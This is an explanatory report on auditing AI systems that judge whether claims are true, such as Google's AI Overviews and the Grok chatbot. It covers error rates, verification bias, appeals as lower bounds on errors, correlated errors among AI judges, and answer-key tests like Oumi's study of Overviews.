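# Auditing AI systems that decide which claims are true

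## What it means for an AI system to label claims true or false

A truth-labelling system is an AI system whose output treats a claim as true, false, misleading or unfit to use. The verdict is sometimes explicit, as when a chatbot answers that a photo is fake, but it is often only implied. A search engine that writes "the museum closes at six" treats that claim as true, and a program that drops a web page from training text treats the page as unfit to use. An audit is a check of such verdicts by someone who can find the errors and report them.

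These systems now judge claims for a large part of the public. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* puts the audience of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results, at more than 2.5 billion people a month. On the social network X, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for a fact-check between February and September 2025, all addressed to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. That came to 7.6% of all interactions with the two. (Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported almost 1.4 million requests from the same working paper, with the same 7.6%; the totals presumably come from different drafts.)

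### One fake photograph in three systems

In 2026 an accident on a Ryanair flight nearly pulled a passenger out through a cabin window. Someone used an AI image generator to make a picture of the window, and it circulated as a real photograph. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, established that it was fake. This section uses the simple claim that the photo shows the window as its example.

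When a reader types "is the Ryanair window photo real" into Google, the company's software first determines whether to show an Overview. Google does not publish the rules, so outsiders have to infer them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Questions drew an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. For questions that began with "is", like this one, the figure was 55.5%.

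If Google is going to show an AI Overview for a query, a model can turn the query into several related searches. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised version of its language model Gemini then works with the ordinary ranking systems to write an answer with links to supporting pages. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight links per answer. Nearly 30% of the linked sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

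The searcher sees the answer, but nobody tells the airline, or whoever posted the picture, that it exists. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a searcher who spots a mistake can press a thumbs-down icon, choose "Report a problem" and add details. Google promises neither a reply nor a correction on that page. In *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, Southern (2026) reported in August that Google was rolling out an opt-out for website owners. The opt-out controls whether a site's pages are used in the answer, so an owner who objects to what an Overview tells people can withdraw the site, but doing so does not correct the mistake.

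On X, one user posts the picture, and another tags Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, in a reply and asks whether it is true. According to X's help page, Grok can search public posts and the web before answering, or skip the search. The model then builds its text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the most likely continuations. Its answer appears under the post, where everyone who reads the thread can see it, including the user who posted the picture. That user can argue back in the thread, and xAI's *Consumer FAQs* invite users to rate a response and explain what is wrong with it, but neither step obliges anyone to change the reply. The post may also receive a Community Note, a short correction that volunteers or AI programs write and other users rate.

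The third system filters training data for language models and doesn't present its verdicts to an audience. Developers collect web pages in enormous numbers, extract the text and run a model that saves a quality score for each document to a file. Documents that score below a cut-off never enter the training set. One page reports that a dramatic photo shows the Ryanair window, and another explains that the photo is fake. Quality filters typically score how a page reads, not whether its claims are true, so a fluent page that repeats the error can outscore a clumsy page that corrects it. The author of a rejected page normally never learns of the rejection and so cannot object to it, and people who later use the trained model cannot tell which pages are missing.

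### False alarms, misses and coverage

In a truth-labelling system, a false alarm is a true claim labelled false, or sound text thrown out, and a miss is a false claim labelled true or left unlabelled. When Full Fact asked several models about the Ryanair picture, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described it as real, which makes three misses. Grok also raised false alarms in the same trial, denying that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York and that Reform UK, a British political party, had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

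Some errors are hard to classify as successes or false alarms. Footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates circulated with a wrong caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed it as AI-generated. A warning on the post would have been right, but the reason was wrong because the footage was genuine. This counts as a success if the auditor scores the post and a false alarm if the auditor scores the statement about the video. Auditors have to decide which to score before they start counting.

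A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of a system's errors are false claims labeled true and how many are true claims labeled false. If five claims in a hundred are false, a system that labels every claim true is 95% accurate but misses every false one. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies of fact-checking with language models, reports that accuracy is widely used but can mislead when one label is much more common than the other.

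Coverage is the share of false claims that receive any visible verdict. A system whose verdicts are all correct still protects few people if its coverage is low. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a corrective note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the figure was 20.5%. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that it labels twice as many posts on a given day as its old US fact-checking programme did. These statements can both be true, since the notes may be on posts that AFP never looked at. Nobody has a list of all the false claims on Instagram, so every coverage figure depends on a substitute for that list, such as the posts AFP fact-checked.

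The stand-in is an example of a reference standard, the answer key or human verdict against which an auditor scores a system. A reference standard can be wrong, as when a pupil loses a mark for a correct answer because of a misprint in the exam key. It can also measure something narrower than readers suppose. Xu and colleagues compared the statements in each Overview with the pages it cited, so an Overview that faithfully repeats a mistaken page would pass. Its answer is false even though it is grounded, meaning that its cited sources support it.

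Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a verdict and have it changed. A parking fine is usually contestable because the ticket gives a reference number, an address and a deadline, and an official at that address can cancel the fine. The thumbs-down button under an Overview is more like a comment card in a hotel lobby. It lets users object but gives them no way to get the verdict changed, however carefully someone reads their feedback.

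### Settled, disputed and not yet known

All of these terms assume that someone can establish the right verdict, which is possible for the Ryanair picture or for who is mayor of New York, but not for everything people ask. Google warned in its 2025 document that AI Mode, its conversational search, may give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and that an answer may favour the view most common on the web. An auditor can check an answer's claims about an iguana's diet or lifespan. Whether an iguana is a good pet is a matter of judgement, and the most an auditor can ask is that the answer present it as one.

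*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Asmolov to build AI systems that "surface competing interpretations" instead of deciding what is true. This seems right for disputed interpretations, but it would be a mistake for the Ryanair picture because it would present a fake as one of two points of view.

Breaking news is harder, because the right verdict in the first hours is often that nobody knows yet. For a while, the only pages that mention a new fake are also the ones spreading it. Google has loosened its policy on showing Overviews for news. Google (2024) aimed not to show them for hard news at all. A year later it said that Overviews "may not appear" for breaking stories, and Southern reported that by August 2026 Top Stories were appearing inside them. On 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II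 Moon launch, Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 32.1% of their queries, more than double the average for the whole period. However, they found no general tendency for busier topics to draw more Overviews.

Full Fact found that during Iran's missile attacks on Israel, Grok identified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv, and both Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. The reporters asked their questions just before publishing their own articles, so the correct locations were known, but the fact-check was not yet online for a model to find. A model in that position can still avoid error by answering that it cannot confirm the location. An audit of breaking news therefore has to record the time of each verdict and accept "unconfirmed" as a correct answer, because otherwise it rewards guessing.

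### From fact-checkers to crowds to models

For roughly a decade, professional fact-checkers supplied many of the verdicts on the largest social networks. According to Stremlau and colleagues, fact-checking began to grow rapidly in the mid-2010s, when platforms, especially Meta, started paying for it. Meta's software flagged posts for fact-checkers, who chose which claims to investigate, reported on them using primary sources and interviews, and issued a rating. PolitiFact, one of the partners, explained that Meta then reduced the distribution of posts rated misleading or false and notified people who had shared them. According to Poynter (2025), people could appeal a rating, correct the post and have the rating removed. Meta's rules kept fact-checkers away from political speech, which left a large gap in coverage.

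In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's. Stremlau and colleagues describe three crises behind the wider retreat: funding fell; AI tools began to compete with human checkers, who were themselves turning to AI to work faster with less money; and populist movements and advocates of unrestricted speech online came to treat fact-checkers as censors.

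Besides who writes the verdict, the two kinds of programme differ in what happens to a post and its copies. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that a note on Meta's platforms does not reduce a post's distribution. A note also attaches to a single post, so an identical copy needs a new note and a new round of ratings, whereas Meta's software applied a fact-checker's verdict to every copy it could match. Mündges compares the 50,000 or so notes published in the US over a year and a half with the 49.34 million items that carried a fact-check label in the EU during 2025. The second number counts copies and the first mostly does not, and Mündges knew of no comparable figure for the old US programme. The matching also means that the old system already partly automated the labelling of claims as true or false, since humans reached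 the verdict but software spread it, and would have spread a wrong match just as fast.

Meta has not finished replacing fact-checking with Community Notes outside the United States. In September 2026 it began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, without showing them to the public or stopping fact-checking. Its own oversight board urged it to keep the fact-checkers alongside the notes (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Mündges complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep them. On X, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*, six AI accounts run by the company itself wrote 55% of the notes that raters approved for display in September.

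### What an audit needs

Full Fact's trial is a good test of how much an outsider can do alone. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were about to cover, put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and asked it again after publishing the article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

An audit needs a sample that the operator did not choose, since a company that selects the answers an inspector sees can select good ones. Full Fact's claims came from its own newsroom, so the AI companies did not choose them. But they were all claims suspicious enough to investigate, and Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not yield an error rate. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves.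 Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website they "were consistently debunked".

Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when a model could find the published fact-checks. The errors were also not limited to old models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact placed in Google's most recent generation, accepted a fake image of the Earth seen from a Moon crater. The point about developer access is fair, and outsiders cannot easily get around it, because the public cannot tell which version of a model they are using in an app.

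The auditor also needs a standard to judge by. Full Fact used its own articles, which readers can inspect and dispute, but which remain the work of one organisation. The checker also has to reach a verdict without relying on the output under test or on a model likely to share its mistakes. Full Fact's first round of questions met this condition. The second round met it less fully, because several models corrected themselves by citing the Full Fact article they were being judged against. Their answers are useful evidence about whether a correction reaches the models, but little evidence about how the same models would handle the next fake.

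Finally, someone must have the power to get an error fixed, and Full Fact could only publish its findings and wait. This worked for the Ryanair picture, and every model that had been wrong about it later gave the right answer. It worked only in part for a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok then gave the right answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described the image as real. In another case, Grok's corrected answer dropped a remark it had wrongly attributed to Mamdani but introduced a new error by denying that he was mayor. X did not respond to a request for comment on Grok's errors.

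Full Fact concludes that no independent, public-interest mechanism exists to evaluate these services. It has a stake in that conclusion because it is building a benchmark, but none of the company replies it printed pointed to such a mechanism. Operators have access that outsiders lack. Google can sample real traffic and change the product the same day, and its 2025 document describes quality raters, adversarial testing and user feedback, all of which Google controls. Outsiders are in a worse position to audit a training filter than a chatbot or search engine, because they cannot sample the rejected pages unless the developer publishes them.

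## What samples, appeals and a second AI can reveal about errors

Full Fact's 39 examples of chatbot errors show that chatbots get fact-checks wrong, but not how often. To find an error rate, an auditor has to use the few verdicts someone has checked to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Random samples, appeals and a second AI model can all help, but each misses different errors. This section uses an invented example because nobody has a full list of a real system's errors, which makes it hard to see which ones each method misses.

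Suppose a system judges 1,000,000 claims, of which 5% are false. It flags 90% of the false claims and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones.

| Invented system | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| True claims | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system wrongly flags one true claim in twenty, yet 51% of its flags are false alarms. True claims outnumber false ones nineteen to one, so the true claims it wrongly flags outnumber the false claims it catches, even though it catches most of them.

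Precision is the share of flags that are right. If p is the share of claims that are false (the base rate), c the share of false claims the system catches, and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The invented system's precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%. If half the claims were false, its precision would be 95%, and if only 1% were false, 15%. So a system could do very well on posts that users had already reported, yet be wrong in most of its flags on ordinary traffic, even though the software is the same. Precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in real use unless the base rates are similar. To reach 90% precision with 5% of claims false, the invented system would have to cut its wrongful flags from one true claim in 20 to about one in 190.

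### Random samples

An auditor who can draw flagged claims at random needs only a small sample. In a sample of 1,000, about 514 would turn out to be true. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.514 × 0.486 / 1,000), about 3 percentage points, so the auditor could report that between 48% and 54% of flags are wrong. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of flags, so 1,000 claims would also be enough for a system with 90 million flags.

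Misses are much harder to count. Only 0.55% of the passed claims are false, so a random sample of 1,000 contains five or six misses on average, and the count typically varies from about two to ten by chance. If the auditor finds five, a standard 95% interval runs from 1,500 to 10,600 misses among all the passed claims, and the system's catch rate could be anywhere from 81% to 97%. To estimate the number of misses to within 10%, reviewers would have to check nearly 70,000 passed claims.

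The reviewers' own mistakes also matter more here. If they wrongly call 1% of true claims false, they will report about ten misses that didn't happen in the sample of 1,000, alongside the five or six real ones. Among the flagged claims, the same error rate would change the count of false alarms by about five in 514.

An auditor can get more from a small budget by sampling more heavily where errors seem likely, for example among claims that the system passed with low confidence. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The auditor then has to weight each claim in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a claim that was ten times as likely to be selected gets a tenth of the weight. Without these weights, the auditor still finds more errors but can't estimate the system's error rate from them.

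### Why appeals make a bad estimate

Appeals take an auditor no effort to collect because the people affected pick out the errors themselves, but this self-selection also makes appeals a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose that people appeal 1,000 of the invented system's 92,500 flags, and that reviewers reverse 700 of them, all correctly. The reversals are 70% of appeals and 0.76% of all flags. Neither figure is close to 51%, the true share of flags that are false alarms. The appeal record doesn't show how far off they are, because a system with only 700 false alarms, all of them appealed, could leave the same record as this one, which has 47,500.

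This is selective observation, or seeing the correct answer only for some cases. Medical statisticians call it verification bias and have studied it for decades. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without the researchers noticing it.

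Checking flagged claims more often than passed ones distorts the measured error rates, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. Suppose the auditors of the invented system check every flagged claim but only a random tenth of the passed ones. They see 45,000 caught falsehoods and 500 misses, so the catch rate looks like 99% instead of 90%. They also see 47,500 false alarms and 90,250 correctly passed claims, so the system seems to wrongly flag 34% of true claims instead of 5%. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the correction applies the proportions among the checked cases to the unchecked ones. Here that means multiplying the 500 misses and the 90,250 correctly passed claims by ten, which restores the right rates.

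The correction works here because chance alone decided which passed claims the auditors checked. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, estimates of how often a test result is right stay unbiased if the decision to check depends only on that result, but not if it also depends on other facts about the patient. Appeals don't meet this condition, because people are more likely to appeal when they know their claim is true, have the time or have lost money, and the platform's records don't show any of these things. The correction is also unreliable when it is based on few misses, as the PSA paper found in simulations, and a modest sample of passed claims contains only a handful.

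Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied a version in which some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so their cases show some of the missing outcomes. A single automated system that applies one threshold doesn't allow this comparison. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the problem is still central to evaluating AI, because the data come from the decision process that the AI is meant to improve.

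### Appeals as a lower bound

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, cite both lines of work but conclude that appeals can prove a minimum number of errors even if they cannot estimate the total. All three work at Meta and write about automated removal of posts, but their reasoning also applies to flags.

Let R be the number of automated removals reversed on appeal, and F the unknown number that were wrongful. If each reversal concerns a different removal and the reviewer was right to reverse it, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrongful ones, so R ≤ F. This holds regardless of who appealed or why, though if few people appeal, R is small and the bound is weak. Later appeals can only raise R, so a company can also check the bound every day without the usual statistical penalty for looking repeatedly.

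Some reversals are undeserved, for instance because a reviewer restored a post out of goodwill. If ε is the share of such reversals, the bound becomes F ≥ (1 − ε)R. The company has exceeded its error budget b, the share of wrongful removals that it said in advance it would tolerate, if (1 − ε)R/D is greater than b. In the paper's made-up example, a company with a 3% budget reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. It could be within its budget only if more than 36% of those reversals were undeserved.

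For the invented system, 700 reversals prove that at least 0.76% of flags were wrong. If the operator had promised at most 0.5%, the appeals alone would show that it broke the promise, unless more than a third of the reversals were undeserved. If it had promised 3%, the same test would detect a broken promise only with more than 2,775 reversals. With 700, even a system that was wrong in half its flags would pass. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such a result as "no contradiction detected", and as uninformative wherever so few decisions are open to appeal that R could never reach the budget.

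Most of the assumptions concern bookkeeping:

- Each reversal must belong to the batch of decisions under study, and count once. A company that compares March's reversals with March's removals breaks this rule, because some of the reversals concern February's removals.
- The appeal reviewer must apply the same policy to the same evidence. A reviewer who restores posts when in doubt is using a different standard.
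- The company must fix the target before it sees the results, and the target must apply to that batch.

If the numbers appear to show a breach, Agarwal and colleagues would first suspect a problem with the records, such as a log that mixes successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after a faulty classifier removed them.

User reports give a similar bound on misses. If a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports about items it had left up, it caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%, of the violations. This holds only if the million counts all such items the platform removed, by any route.

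Agarwal and colleagues say they first built a test that combines appeals with a sample, and they show that it doesn't detect bad moderation. An audit of the sample puts an upper limit on the number of wrongful removals, appeals put a lower limit on it, and the company raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper one. For the invented system, a correct audit would put the upper limit at around 50,000 wrongful flags, while rightful reversals, which set the lower limit, cannot exceed the real 47,500. If the system got worse, both numbers would rise. The alarm can go off only if the audit or the records are wrong, which is useful to know.

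The paper does not apply any of this to data. Its only real appeal figures are EU-wide totals, which cannot be used to test any one company's target, and it finds no duty in EU law to declare a target in advance. The paper also acknowledges that the test creates a bad incentive, because a company can pass it by granting fewer appeals.

A more basic limitation is that "wrong" here means inconsistent with the company's own policy. If the policy, the model and the appeal reviewers all treat a true claim as false, the appeal fails, R stays low, and the test misses the error. Agarwal and colleagues call these shared blind spots and can only recommend more varied reviewers and fresh test cases.

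### A second model

A company can also have another AI model recheck every verdict, which no team of people could do at this scale. How much this helps depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same claims. If each model errs with probability e and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability e² + r·e(1 − e). This probability rises from e² when the errors are independent (r = 0) to e when the models always err together (r = 1).

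Suppose a second, equally good model judges all the claims in the invented example. The right-hand column uses a correlation of 0.56, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured among three leading models.

| Invented system with a second model | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| First model's misses that the second catches | 4,500 | 1,980 |
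| Misses that both models share | 500 | 3,020 |
| True claims that both models flag | 2,375 | 27,645 |
| Precision if a flag requires both models | 94% | 61% |

If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it nearly solves the precision problem and finds nine in ten misses. At 0.56, it finds two in five. Anyone who treated its agreement as proof would then leave 3,020 falsehoods in place and be more confident than before that they were true.

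Disagreement between the models is still useful. About 9% of the passed claims that the second model flags are real misses, compared with 0.55% of all passed claims. A person who checks 1,000 of the flagged claims will find about 90 misses, rather than the five or six they would find in a random sample of passed claims. The 9% share is the same in both columns, but the columns differ in how many misses the second model also passes.

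### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

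Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. An auditor who uses an AI model as the reference standard risks overrating a system for the same reason.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models in a way that allows for accuracy, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Across 130 models, this similarity rose with capability. Nine models then judged free-text answers without a key, and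 each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. The evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues point out, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

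Panels of models have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The models were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

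Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger correlation between the errors of newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the key were wrong, three judges with independent errors would all lose marks on the same items, and at 92% measured accuracy their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested for this with ten weaker models by flipping up to 10% of the answers in the key, and the correlation barely moved. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad answers in the key made little difference.

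This objection applies less to forecasting, because forecasts are scored against what actually happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. So the models do share errors, but how strongly their errors correlate on fact-checks is uncertain, since none of these correlations comes from checking news or social media posts.

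Switching to another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, and 21 judge set-ups provided as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different companies. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems reported by AI reviewers overlapped by 52% between two reviews by the same model and by 37–46% between reviews by different models. A different model therefore notices some new problems, though these figures don't show how much the problems that both models miss overlap.

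More sophisticated vote counting does not fix this either. The best stable method Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend having people label a small trusted set, about 100 examples in their experiments, to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. That is sensible for the preference judgements they studied, where errors are common. In the invented system, though, about 0.3% of the claims that both models pass are shared misses, so a random sample of 100 of these claims would usually contain no shared misses.

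### Models that write the test

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-AUDIT*, have AI models write the test as well as mark it. GPT-4o performs every role, under different instructions:

1. An "Appraiser" lists types of fact-checking problem, such as claims that need several steps of reasoning or headlines that don't match their story.
2. An "Inquirer" writes ten test claims for each type, some with evidence or a simulated comment thread, and a "Quality Inspector" repairs weak ones, partly with the help of Wikipedia searches.
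3. The model under audit gives a verdict on each claim (factual, non-factual or not enough information) and justifies it.
4. An "Evaluator" produces a reference answer, compares the two and gives a grade from 1 to 10. A grade of 3 or less counts as a failure, even if the verdict was right but the justification was poor.
5. A "Prober" reads the record of earlier answers and writes new claims designed to be harder for that model. The Appraiser then adds new problem types based on what went wrong.

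An audit of one model costs about $25 and takes six hours. Lin and colleagues ran it on 13 models, all released by 2024. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, at 12%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 16%. Llama 2 13B had the highest, at 57%. When GPT-4o had to judge claims without evidence, its failure rate was 23%. The method can also find errors that counting correct verdicts would miss. In one case, GPT-4o correctly accepted a claim that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but its justification converted this to 91 centimetres instead of 89.

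Because the Prober looks for weak points, these failure rates do not measure how often a model errs in ordinary use. This search is importance sampling, but the final score leaves out the weights that would correct for it. Lin and colleagues say that the true distribution of claims is unknown and present the result as an upper bound on a model's limitations. Each model also faces different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable between models.

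GPT-4o's first place is hard to interpret, since it also wrote the questions, supplied the reference answers and graded the responses. If GPT-4o gets a fact wrong, the error can enter the reference answers, and GPT-4o is then marked right while a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Kim and colleagues' results on AI judges give good reason to expect this. Three human fact-checkers inspected 600 of the test items and accepted 90% of the reference answers and 89% of the grades. With about one reference answer in ten in doubt, the four-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B is too small to show which is the better fact-checker. Lin and colleagues also replaced the AI-written starting claims with claims from an existing test set, and GPT-4o's failure rate on complex claims barely changed, from 14.05% to 14.24%. This suggests that the starting claims did not favour GPT-4o, although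 GPT-4o still graded the responses in this test.

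## Tests of AI search answers against an answer key

*FACT-AUDIT* has a model write the questions and the reference answers. A simpler kind of test uses a fixed list of questions whose answers people have already looked up, and counts how many the system gets right. The New York Times commissioned a test of this kind on Google's AI Overviews from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published it in April 2026. The Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

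### How Oumi ran the test

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. Each has a single answer, often a date or a name. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Software typed each question into Google as a user would, tried again if no Overview appeared, and took a screenshot. GPT-5 then compared the text of the Overview with the answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared every claim in the Overview with the text Google cited. Google switched Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds.

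Some of the errors came from poor sources and some from misreading good ones. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

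The results cover fewer than 4,326 answers because Oumi needed links to particular passages to check citations. It dropped any Overview whose passages it could not find, which left 1,609 in the Gemini 3 round. Of these, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and grounded, meaning here that the cited text supported every claim.

The Times also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the rounds, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeated this. Webb's breakdown shows that these are percentages of all answers, right and wrong, and that they cover only the 158 questions with usable Overviews in both rounds. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 158 questions, but the gain in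 accuracy on the same questions, from 89% to 94%, could be due to chance.

### More accurate but harder to check

Answers could improve while their support got worse because the two scores measure different things. GPT-5 graded only the reply to the question, so an Overview that gave the right year for the Marley museum but added a wrong ticket price would still count as correct. HallOumi++ graded everything, so a single extra remark with no source made an answer ungrounded.

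Answer length therefore strongly affects how many answers count as fully supported. The 1,609 Overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited text supported 67% of them. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, 30% of three-claim answers would be fully supported, but only 20% of four-claim answers. A newer model that adds one more claim per answer could look much less grounded without being less accurate. Webb gives no answer lengths for the two rounds, so it isn't clear how much of the change length explains.

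A model can also answer from what it learned in training and attach links afterwards. A better model retains more facts from training, so it is right more often, including when the linked page doesn't contain the answer. This would produce the pattern Oumi found, but outsiders can't confirm this explanation because Google does not reveal what text the model received.

The test also has a limitation that the press coverage missed. Oumi compared each claim only with the cited passages, and Webb concedes that Gemini may have used other parts of the same pages. So the 56% probably overstates how often a reader who opened the link and read the full page would fail to confirm an answer, though it may be a fair measure for a reader who checks only the highlighted passage.

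Grounding is also only a weak sign that an Overview is correct. The cited text supported 68% of claims in the correct Overviews and about half in the incorrect ones.

### Errors in the answer key

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble real searches. Google also objected, in a statement to Ortiz (2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*), that Oumi used one AI to grade another.

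The complaint about AI grading is the weakest of the three where accuracy is concerned. GPT-5 was given the answer key, so it only had to check whether two dates matched, not recall when the museum opened. That makes the shared errors described in the previous section less of a danger, though automatic graders still make more mistakes on long replies than on short ones. The check on support is harder to trust. Oumi reviewed a sample of 25 accurate Overviews by hand and found that HallOumi wrongly passed no claims and wrongly failed about 3%. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small and Oumi sells tools for building such models.

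In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), all at Google, cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They made most of the cuts to remove near-duplicates, balance the topics, and drop questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI use, not because the answer key was wrong.

Only one stage dealt mainly with doubtful answers. The team removed 145 of the 1,218 questions remaining at that stage (12%) because they were ambiguous or because sources disagreed. It also corrected some answers but did not report how many. The 12% is also a poor estimate of the share of bad questions in the full set, because at earlier stages the team had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong. Good models will all appear to get a question wrong if its key is wrong, so this preference concentrated bad questions in the group that the team went on to check.

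If 5% of the answer key were wrong and Overviews had answered all those questions correctly, their real accuracy would be about 96% instead of 91%. But errors in the key can also inflate the score of a system that relied on the same mistaken page as the person who wrote the key.

Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the original and corrected sets are within about three points of each other. That small difference understates the effect of correcting the answer key, because Haas and colleagues also made the corrected set harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without web search rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after they dealt with conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. It fell to 55.6 when they then removed questions that all the leading models got right.

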